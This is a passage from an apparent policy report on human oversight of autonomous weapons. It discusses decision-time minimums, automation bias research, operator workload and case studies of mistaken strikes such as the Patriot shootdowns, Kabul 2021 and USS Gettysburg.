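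### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. The group wants human approval to be the default, so that anyone who removes it has to justify doing so. It also wants companies to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they win a contract.

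The five-second minimum would rule out some bad arrangements, such as a two-second veto period for a parked vehicle. It would not be enough in the bus example, where the operator needs seven seconds. The group calls five seconds the lower limit of what can work and says it does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

However, the group argues that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in time when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. A ten-second engagement that gave the operator five seconds to respond would comply with the proposed law, even though it would be too short by the group's own standard.

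The exemption causes another problem because part of the group's historical case rests on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Patriot is a defensive system that the law might well exempt. The minimum would make more difference to an aircraft hunting for parked vehicles, because a few extra seconds' delay usually matters little there.

Under consent control, nothing stops an operator from approving after one second. A designer could disable the approve button for the first five seconds, but the operator might not spend that time looking at the target.

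### Where the five seconds come from

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, people need roughly three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, or knowledge of what is around them and what it is doing. The group says this understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It cites a 2011 report for Canada's defence research agency on decision aids for telling friend from foe, and a study of automated cars, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017).

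Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, the participant placed the cars on a map and marked whether each one was going faster or slower than their own car, or at the same speed. How much time they needed depended on what they had to remember:

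| What participants reproduced | When extra viewing time stopped helping measurably |
|---|---|
| Sideways position, which mostly meant the lane | About 3 seconds |
| Number of cars | About 7 seconds |
| Overall position of the cars | About 12 seconds |
| Relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

The proposal's figures of three and seven seconds match the two easiest parts of the task. No clip lasted five seconds. Lu and colleagues concluded that "it is not possible to give a generic recommendation of the lead time", because it depends heavily on how complex the traffic is. They also thought their results might underestimate the time needed, since the participants had no other task and knew they would have to reproduce the scene.

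Participants who felt they had enough time did not do significantly better than those who felt rushed. If the same is true of operators, an air force has to test whether a decision window is long enough by measuring how many errors operators catch, rather than by asking them.

Other driving studies suggest similar or longer times. In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers took over from an automated system 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that the drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving. A follow-up by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), *Take over!*, reports that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds. *Tunneled In* (2017), which gave 30 drivers 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve, found that drivers busy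 with another task needed longer, which matters here because a fighter pilot directing a CCA is always busy with another task.

### Do driving results apply to targeting?

Evidence on drivers taking over from automated cars applies only loosely to an operator checking a target. The driver has to work out where several cars are and how fast they are moving, whereas the operator has to decide what one vehicle is and may have been watching it for minutes.

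Recognition can be very fast. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second and detected 70% of obvious cancers, compared with 98% when they had unlimited time. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30% and 74%. A bus in the open may be like an obvious cancer, which an expert sees almost at once, while one half hidden by trees may be more like a subtle cancer. Extra time would help a lot with the half-hidden bus, but some operators would still miss it.

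Other differences probably make the operator slower to react than a driver. The operator may have a blurred picture, and the software has already labelled the vehicle a launcher. An operator who has approved the attack also has to reverse a decision made seconds earlier. The operator may also want to be more certain before acting, because stopping a strike unnecessarily may let a real launcher escape, while braking unnecessarily usually does little harm.

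A five-second minimum is a sensible protection against extremely short windows, but the research on driving doesn't support choosing five seconds over four or eight. Congress could instead require each weapons program to measure how long trained operators take to catch planted wrong targets on its own displays. The program would then set its minimum based on the slower results.

### Accepting the machine's answer

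Operators who have enough time to check a target may still not check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. An operator can act on bad advice, for example by approving an attack on the bus because it is labelled "launcher", or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by not looking at the vehicle again because no alert appeared.

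In early research on weapons, Cummings studied the controls for the US Navy's redirectable Tactical Tomahawk missile, and tests of a simple decision aid revealed a potential for automation bias. Because the aid was a rough prototype, the tests are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it would affect a crew using a finished system. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions, Cummings advised against high levels of automation in military command and control, because the situations are risky and complex and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

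### The simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. Each participant did the following 12 times:

1. The participant watched eight aerial images flash past, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians.
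2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. It chose at random, but the participant did not know this.
4. The participant kept or changed the answer, then decided whether to fire.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said it could be wrong. Most participants still changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

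| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

After the robot disagreed, the online group did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% with a machine that showed its answer in a text box. A plain targeting display could therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

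But these were memory tests. Once the symbol had gone, participants could not find the answer by looking harder at the image, and those who were unsure had some reason to trust an adviser that seemed competent. The bus's windows are visible, so the operator has evidence independent of the software. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend the task to model real military target identification. The experiments show how readily people defer to a machine when they are uncertain, but the 58% and 67% are not failure rates for drone crews.

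Participants who first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who first identified enemies. This suggests a reluctance to kill gives some protection when people form their own view before they hear the machine's.

### Friend or enemy, in seven seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

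Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, which helps explain why it is much lower than the results from the simulated drone strikes. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the participant about half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser had supported, participants gave way in roughly 45% of disagreements.

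Some of those changes were improvements, because the adviser was sometimes right. The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. During practice they identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who got all five right changed their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. Trained crews should be better at the task, so they may be harder to mislead.

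People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit and hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not show how much time pressure alone mattered. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the 2004 Cummings paper, among other work, for the claim that automation bias grows as time runs short. This seems likely, but the nine-country experiment only weakly supports it.

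Human advisers were persuasive too. When the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, participants followed the human analyst more often than the AI. A second person is therefore a better safeguard if they judge the target before hearing the first person's opinion.

### What the public can show about crews

Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that there was no reason to expect the public to perform differently from the people who do this job in the military, but these results suggest otherwise.

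This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from cadets, not drone crews. The cadets volunteered for an online survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues also say they cannot prove that military education caused the difference. People who choose West Point may already differ from other students.

Experiments on the public can reveal general human tendencies, such as deferring more when unsure, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a trained crew will fail to recognise that a target is a bus. Crews know what launchers look like, have practised the procedure, and face consequences that a survey cannot reproduce. Some of these differences should help them, but fatigue and fear of letting a real launcher escape could make them perform worse.

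Morrison, Kelly and colleagues reported that even experienced US Navy decision makers periodically lost track of the situation in demanding scenarios, and that existing displays served them poorly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

### Better software can make a worse supervisor

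Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software correctly identify 500 launchers has little reason to expect that the next vehicle it labels a launcher will be a bus.

More accurate software can be safer overall even if operators become worse at catching its errors. Suppose one version proposes a wrong target in 1 of every 100 attacks, and operators catch 60% of the errors. Over 10,000 attacks, 40 wrong strikes go ahead. If a better version makes a tenth as many errors but operators relax and catch only 20% of them, 8 go ahead.

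An air force could underestimate wrong strikes if it combines the new software's low error rate with the catch rate that operators achieved with the old software. It would then expect 4 wrong strikes instead of 8. To avoid this, it would need to measure the catch rate again after each major update. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, because software that does well in a desert may do badly in a forest after operators have stopped checking it closely.

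### Consent and veto

It is hard to find a public experiment with trained crews and planted wrong targets that directly compares consent and veto control over weapon release. The simulated drone strikes were closer to consent control because participants had to choose whether to fire.

Veto control would probably let more wrong strikes through, because it lacks the approval step, which is at least a prompt to look.

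Consent and veto control may also differ morally. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An operator with a mild doubt might therefore press neither "approve" nor "stop". This would save the bus under consent control, but under veto control the operator would have to press "stop" to save it.

An operator who has to approve every attack may start to press the button automatically. If the first 99 approvals were routine, a bored operator may give the hundredth little more attention than under veto control.

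### One operator, several aircraft

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force acquisition office responsible for buying CCA, warned on 1 December 2026 of a "massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators". Trevithick reports that Cropsey was speaking about operators in general before he turned to CCA. The aircraft will add data from many sensors to what a pilot already has to follow, and Cropsey said that this risks "drowning people in the data". He gave no measurements.

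The more aircraft an operator supervises, the less time they have to check each target. If each aircraft proposes one target every four minutes on average and each check takes 30 seconds, checking the targets from eight aircraft would take all of the operator's time.

Trouble starts well before eight, because proposals do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average wait before the operator starts looking at one:

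average wait = (share of time busy × checking time) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

| Aircraft | Operator busy checking | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% of the time | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 38% | 9 seconds |
| 5 | 63% | 25 seconds |
| 7 | 88% | 105 seconds |
| 8 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from five aircraft to seven adds 40% to the work but roughly quadruples the average wait. Under veto control with a 20-second countdown, many attacks from a group of five would go ahead before the operator had looked at them.

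The calculation is optimistic for a fighter pilot, who has to fly and watch for threats while checking targets. It also assumes that the operator checks every target equally well, but operators would probably speed up as the queue grew. The average wait would then look acceptable only because each check had become less thorough.

Waiting also affects attacks that are already under way. If the bus's windows appeared at a random point in an operator's 30-second check, the check would have an average of 15 seconds left. Finishing it before looking up would, on average, take longer than the 6-second margin in the time budget. An alert could bring the operator back sooner, but only if the software had detected something unusual about the bus.

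### Training, displays and fewer aircraft

One response is to train operators to expect errors. Instructors could plant wrong targets in simulator missions and record how many each crew caught and how long it took. Operators would see the software fail, which they might otherwise rarely see. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, more than from the technology itself. If so, training deserves as much attention as the software. But training cannot help when the first sign of an error appears too late for any abort to work.

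Training can also make crews too distrustful. People sometimes reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A crew that had seen hundreds of planted errors might start to doubt correct warnings, including a warning that a supposed launcher was a bus. Simulator training should therefore reward crews for accepting correct advice as well as for catching mistakes.

Better displays may do more because they help on every mission. Cropsey wants a lethal decision to be "largely intuitive" and compares a good interface to a phone that responds to a touch. A simple display should shorten the recognition and decision steps in the time budget. However, hiding evidence to simplify the display would make automation bias worse.

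A safer design would ask the operator to identify the vehicle before showing the software's label. If the two differed, the aircraft would hold fire until someone had looked more closely. In the simulated drone strikes, participants were more accurate before the robot spoke than after it disagreed, so it makes sense to record the operator's first answer. The question might take several seconds, which is acceptable for a parked vehicle but perhaps not for an approaching missile.

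The aircraft could also request approval only when it has a clear view of the target. Operators would then guess less often, and people seem to defer to the machine most when they are guessing.

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, argued in a 2022 report that how well CCA work with people will matter more in combat than their weapons and sensors. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) reports that she called for the Air Force to involve operators early in development and keep their tasks manageable, and that she wanted pilots to be able to trust the aircraft. Pilots who distrust their drones may not use them, but the experiments suggest that too much trust is also dangerous. Operators need to know when the software is likely to be wrong, for example when it sees only part of a vehicle through trees.

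The simplest remedy is to give each operator fewer aircraft. In the calculation above, going from five aircraft to three cuts the average wait from 25 seconds to 9. But this requires more operators for the same number of aircraft, and air forces will be reluctant to accept that because they want CCA partly to gain more aircraft without needing as many pilots.

A compromise would be to limit how many aircraft can attack at once. One pilot might direct eight aircraft while they patrol or carry sensors, but only one could request permission to fire, and the others would wait until that attack had ended. The pilot would still have to follow all eight, but would never have missiles in flight towards two different targets. In a large air battle, this limit could lead to the loss of aircraft and lives, and commanders would probably want to lift it. The limit would be much easier to keep when the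 targets are parked vehicles.

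## What happened in real cases of mistaken targets?

The public record of mistaken strikes comes mostly from air defence systems and remotely piloted drones. No government seems to have published an inquiry into a mistaken strike by a CCA. This is unsurprising because American CCAs have so far fired only at digital targets.

Air defence cases are the best evidence about veto control, because crews have worked for decades with weapons that can fire by themselves. Drone cases show how people judge ground targets from video. An autonomous combat aircraft would combine features of both, so each kind of case applies only in part. An air defence crew usually has less time than an operator looking at a parked vehicle, and a drone crew usually has more people watching the same target.

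The record also overrepresents failures, because inquiries follow disasters and a crew that notices a mistake and holds fire rarely appears in a public report. The cases can therefore show how stop options fail, but not how often they do.

### The British Tornado, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) coming directly at the battery.

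*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist. The Patriot's semi-automatic mode is a form of consent control, and its automatic mode is a form of veto control. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

So the crew could have held fire or, after launch, called the missile off. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They used neither option because everything in front of them supported the wrong answer:

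- **Classification:** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the threat from Iraq. They were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land.
- **Electronic identification:** The battery sent a coded "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
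- **Backup codes:** The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a dead power supply might have silenced both replies.
- **Communications:** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

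The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The delay would then have corrected the error even if no one had noticed it.

That is a good argument for a pause, but waiting looked dangerous to the Patriot crew because, if the track had been real, the missile would have been about to hit them. The operator of an uncrewed aircraft is usually somewhere else, so a delay puts the aircraft at risk rather than the operator. Waiting should therefore be easier to justify for a CCA than for the crew, except when the aircraft is protecting other people.

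*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had already shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or added it to the operators' training. A Pentagon science panel wrote in 2005 that it was still puzzled about why the system's known trouble telling friend from foe had never led to a robust fix.

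### The US Navy F/A-18, 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready. This kept the speed of automatic mode while adding a human decision.

About ten days later, it led to another shootdown. According to Hawley and *Machine Failing*, the events ran as follows:

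1. Several Patriot radars close together were following the same aircraft, and their signals interfered. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track.
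4. Near the predicted meeting point, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker and looked for a ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Standby worked as a stop option while it was left in place, but the order that removed it was also the command to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Defense Department's later advice to require separate arm and fire messages would address this fault, provided that a person has to send the fire message.

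An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Hawley's view is more persuasive, because the crew had fired at what their screen showed as a ballistic missile, and to abort they would have had to disbelieve the screen before their own missile reached its target. The board may still have been right that the evidence existed, but it would have been of little use if the crew had no particular reason to look for it.

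The same fault could occur on a CCA. An operator might press "resume" to restore a paused aircraft's permission to attack, intending only to let it prepare. If an old target was still in its queue, the aircraft would release a weapon. Designers could prevent this by clearing the queue whenever someone pauses the aircraft, or by displaying a warning such as "this will fire at track 12" before the operator confirms.

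### How unusual were these errors?

*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the 2003 war, or 25%. In one of the three, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft, without causing casualties. Hawley counts two wrong engagements out of 11, or 18%. Either share is alarming, but with so few engagements the true rate could have been much lower or higher.

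After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. This was consent control with a distant approver, and Hawley notes that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time for it. No more Patriots were launched in that war and, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In 1991, a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it.

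The Army's commanding general for air defence later described the crews' problem in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Army added cases like these to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

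### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Several crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing.

*Machine Failing* describes one possible explanation, based on a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The ship's Aegis combat system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked for an update on the old number, the computer would have correctly reported a descending aircraft, but it would have been the Navy aircraft rather than the airliner. A simpler explanation is that someone misread decreasing distance as decreasing altitude.

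If Dotterway's reconstruction is right, the crew checked the target again before firing, as a careful crew should, but the check strengthened their error. An operator directing several CCAs will also refer to targets by number or by tapping a symbol, so the software should never reuse a number during an engagement without a conspicuous warning.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans, a US strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours, using as many as six Reaper drones. A Reaper then fired a Hellfire missile that destroyed the car in a family's courtyard. Jones (2021) reported in *'People's Lives Are in Your Hands'* that the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food charity.

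Intelligence reports had warned that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla in its next attack. That was a weak clue. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Midnight’s Victims*, cites the head of Kabul's traffic police, who said in 2013 that Corollas made up 80% of the city's 700,000 vehicles, or about 560,000 cars. The day's other evidence came from reading ordinary acts as hostile ones:

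| What the team saw | What was probably happening |
|---|---|
| The car stops at a suspected militant house, and the men collect a bag | Ahmadi picks up a laptop that his boss had left at home |
| Men carry jugs and load the car with what look like explosives | Ahmadi fills containers with water, because his neighbourhood had a shortage |
| The car drops off several men in turn | Ahmadi drives colleagues home from work |

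The warning about a Corolla may have been accurate. The next morning, militants fired rockets at the airport from a launcher hidden in the boot of a Corolla. Analysts later considered whether the real safe house was next door to the boss's home.

The team mistook Ahmadi for a militant and had eight hours to discover the error. It also missed the children, but had only about two minutes to notice them. The car backed into the courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit at 4:53. Gregory recounts that Ahmadi sounded the horn as usual, that an 11-year-old son ran out and climbed onto his lap, and that other children came out to watch.

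The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and briefed reporters on 3 November 2021. He found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before launch, but that a viewer could easily have missed this in real time. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief) and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. CNN had reported that September, citing unnamed sources, that seconds before the missile hit, the CIA warned that civilians were in the area, possibly including children.

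Many people could have stopped this strike. The team's commander in Qatar had authority over such attacks, but Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, gave the final approval for this one, according to Gregory. Anyone on the crew or among the analysts could have called an abort before the missile's release. Moving the laser could in principle have diverted the missile in flight, but there may have been nowhere safe to send it in a crowded neighbourhood.

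Nobody did so because the team thought the car could reach the airport within moments and believed the courtyard was clear of civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said that this "was not a rushed strike". By contrast, Said argued that teams carrying out self-defence strikes lack the days they normally have to study a target's routine. A drone operator who spoke to Jones agreed that eight hours is not long, since crews sometimes watch people for weeks or months.

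Both descriptions are fair. The team had plenty of time to watch Ahmadi and used it to collect more evidence for one explanation. Nobody seems to have been assigned to check whether his movements that day also fit those of an aid worker. People chose this target, not the drone's software, and no equipment failed. An autonomous aircraft working from the same intelligence reports could make the same mistake faster, and its operator might see only a short list of suspicious stops instead of the whole day.

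### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at American F/A-18F fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another jet. The ship had misidentified both jets as anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen.

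Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe a long series of faults that the Navy's investigation found. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had failed repeatedly. The crew had reduced the ship's main radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Some people on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the identification fault.

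The Navy later found that other ships also had the software problem that caused the identification fault, so the same mistake might have happened on a second cruiser.

Unlike the Patriot crews, some people recognised this error while some of the loss could still be prevented. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's military lawyer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The crew fired the second missile within about a minute of the first. But the battle watch captain, who could have ordered the firing to stop, did not do so for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times.

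A "cease fire" order stops new shots. In US air defence doctrine, a "hold fire" order also requires crews to stop missiles already in flight if the equipment allows it. Either order in the first minute might have prevented the second launch. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went out, but that people ignored or did not hear them.

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three main causes: too little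 training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

The lawyer could see the error but was not running the engagement. A CCA unit could have the same problem if an analyst notices the bus while the operator is busy. A direct stop button for the analyst would save the minutes that the Gettysburg's strike group spent relaying the news, but it would also lead to some unnecessary stops.

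### Did the ship call off the second missile?

It is unclear from public accounts whether the Gettysburg switched off the second missile's guidance, which would be the fact in this case most relevant to post-launch abort. In December 2024 Fox News reported that the Navy was examining the question. A year later The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without saying who or what deactivated it.

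The second jet's crew gave investigators a different account. They lit the afterburners, prepared to eject, and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile then passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The burnout is weak evidence of why it missed, because missiles of this kind normally coast after using up their fuel. The SM-2 generally relies on the ship's radar to light up the target at the end of its flight, so a ship's crew could make it miss by turning off that beam. The jet's acceleration or an ordinary guidance error could also explain the miss.

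The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The published accounts do not give a reason. Someone may have recognised the mistake by then, or the jet may never have met the conditions for a shot.

Aircraft are still misidentified in the air. A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a military statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The cause was not public by the next day, but findings about it should be directly useful for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs).

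### Minab, 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That November, the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, built by Palantir, uses AI to process intelligence and help people select targets. One strike in the campaign hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

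The competing explanations are not mutually exclusive:

- **Old information.** Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence about the site.
- **Ignored warnings.** Some of the same accounts say that people had raised concerns before the strike.
- **Too much trust in AI.** Officials also blamed over-reliance on the software.
- **No software fault.** Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, as Outlook India reported in September.

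Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A group of senators wrote to the defence secretary about the bombing on 11 March, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

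No one has proven that software proposed the school as a target, or that a person approved it without looking at a recent picture. It is also unclear who received any warnings and whether they could still have stopped the attack. Palantir's statement does not settle the matter, since software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated label. The officials who spoke to reporters may also have preferred to blame the software.

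The pace of the campaign makes shallow checking plausible, since 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April that it was unclear whether analysts in this war had the capacity to assess AI recommendations properly. But the pace alone does not prove that they lacked that capacity. If each target took a reviewer 30 minutes, 21 reviewers on duty at all times could check 1,000 in a day, and staff could have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

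If the error came from old data, a stop option at the moment of release would probably not have helped. A crew has no reason to stop a strike on a school that the database lists as a military building, unless they can see children. An earlier check would have been more useful, such as a rule that no fixed target stays on the list without a recent image and a search for schools and hospitals.

### Strikes that people stopped

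In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved attacks on three Iranian sites and then called them off. This is the clearest public example of a cancelled strike, though it did not involve a mistaken target. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people might die. The New York Times reported that aircraft were in the air and ships in position, but that nobody had fired.

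Conditions for stopping this strike were nearly ideal. Trump had doubts and held the highest authority, the order could still reach everyone, and there were minutes left before weapons release. He also didn't need to recognise anything on a screen, since the estimate of deaths was available before the aircraft took off. The case shows that a large strike can be halted very late, but it provides little evidence about whether an operator would spot a wrong target.

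A strike in the Afghan city of Jalalabad the day before the Kabul strike, in which a Reaper killed an Islamic State planner, is closer to an operator's job. Gregory quotes the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter, who wrote that the people watching the video reportedly waited until the planner's wife and children had left the compound. If this second-hand account is true, the team used a pause successfully. They expected a family to be there and knew what to look for, whereas the team in Kabul had convinced itself that the area was clear.

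Crews have also stopped partway through a mistaken attack. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, followed three vehicles full of civilians. When the passengers got out to pray, a crew member took this as proof that they were enemy fighters, according to the transcript in Gregory's presentation. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed at least 15 people. The helicopter crews reportedly stopped firing when they noticed women. Stopping probably saved some of the survivors, but the first missiles had already hit.

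The missile diversions that Schmitt and King reported from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria would be better evidence than any of these cases. Air forces could publish anonymised records of them, including how much time was left when someone first noticed the problem, without revealing much to an enemy.

### Sorting the failures

The cases fall into three overlapping groups. The times below run from when the crew could act to when it was too late, as far as the public record allows.

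| Type of failure | Case | Time available | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed before impact | Tornado | About 1 minute | A delay, narrower classification criteria, the wider air picture |
| | Kabul, wrong man | 8 hours | Someone assigned to argue for an innocent explanation |
| | Minab, if nobody raised a warning | Unknown | A recent image and a check for schools |
| Noticed too late, or by someone who did not stop it | Gettysburg, second jet | About 1 minute | An immediate order from anyone who saw the error |
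| | Kabul, the children | About 2 minutes | A shared warning channel, a last look at the courtyard |
| | Uruzgan | Hours before the first shot | Doubt about the identification before the attack began |
| Command with an unexpected effect | F/A-18 | Unknown | Separate commands for "ready" and "fire" |
| | Vincennes, on one reconstruction | About 4 minutes | A warning that the track number had changed |

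The Kabul entry for the children depends on CNN's report of a late CIA warning being correct. The strike team itself apparently never noticed the children. Minab would move to the second group if officials did ignore warnings.

A faster or more reliable stop button would have helped mainly with the second group. On the Gettysburg, people knew about the error and an order would have taken seconds. A better button would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers already had a working stop and no reason to use it. For the F/A-18, the stop was already on, and the tactical director turned it off without realising that this would fire the weapon.

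Having more time did not reliably prevent mistakes in these cases. The team in Kabul had eight hours and the Tornado's attackers had one minute, and neither discovered who was in the target. In both cases, the target was labeled a threat early, and the checks mostly drew on the same information. An autonomous combat aircraft will also give its operator a label early, so these cases are probably a fair guide to its most common kind of mistake, even though none of the weapons involved was an autonomous aircraft.

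## Do law and policy require that a strike can be called off?

The law of war requires people to cancel an attack when they realise that the target is civilian, but no treaty expressly requires weapons to have an abort function. US policy goes further and requires an autonomous weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to end the attack or get further instructions from its operator.

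### The duty to cancel

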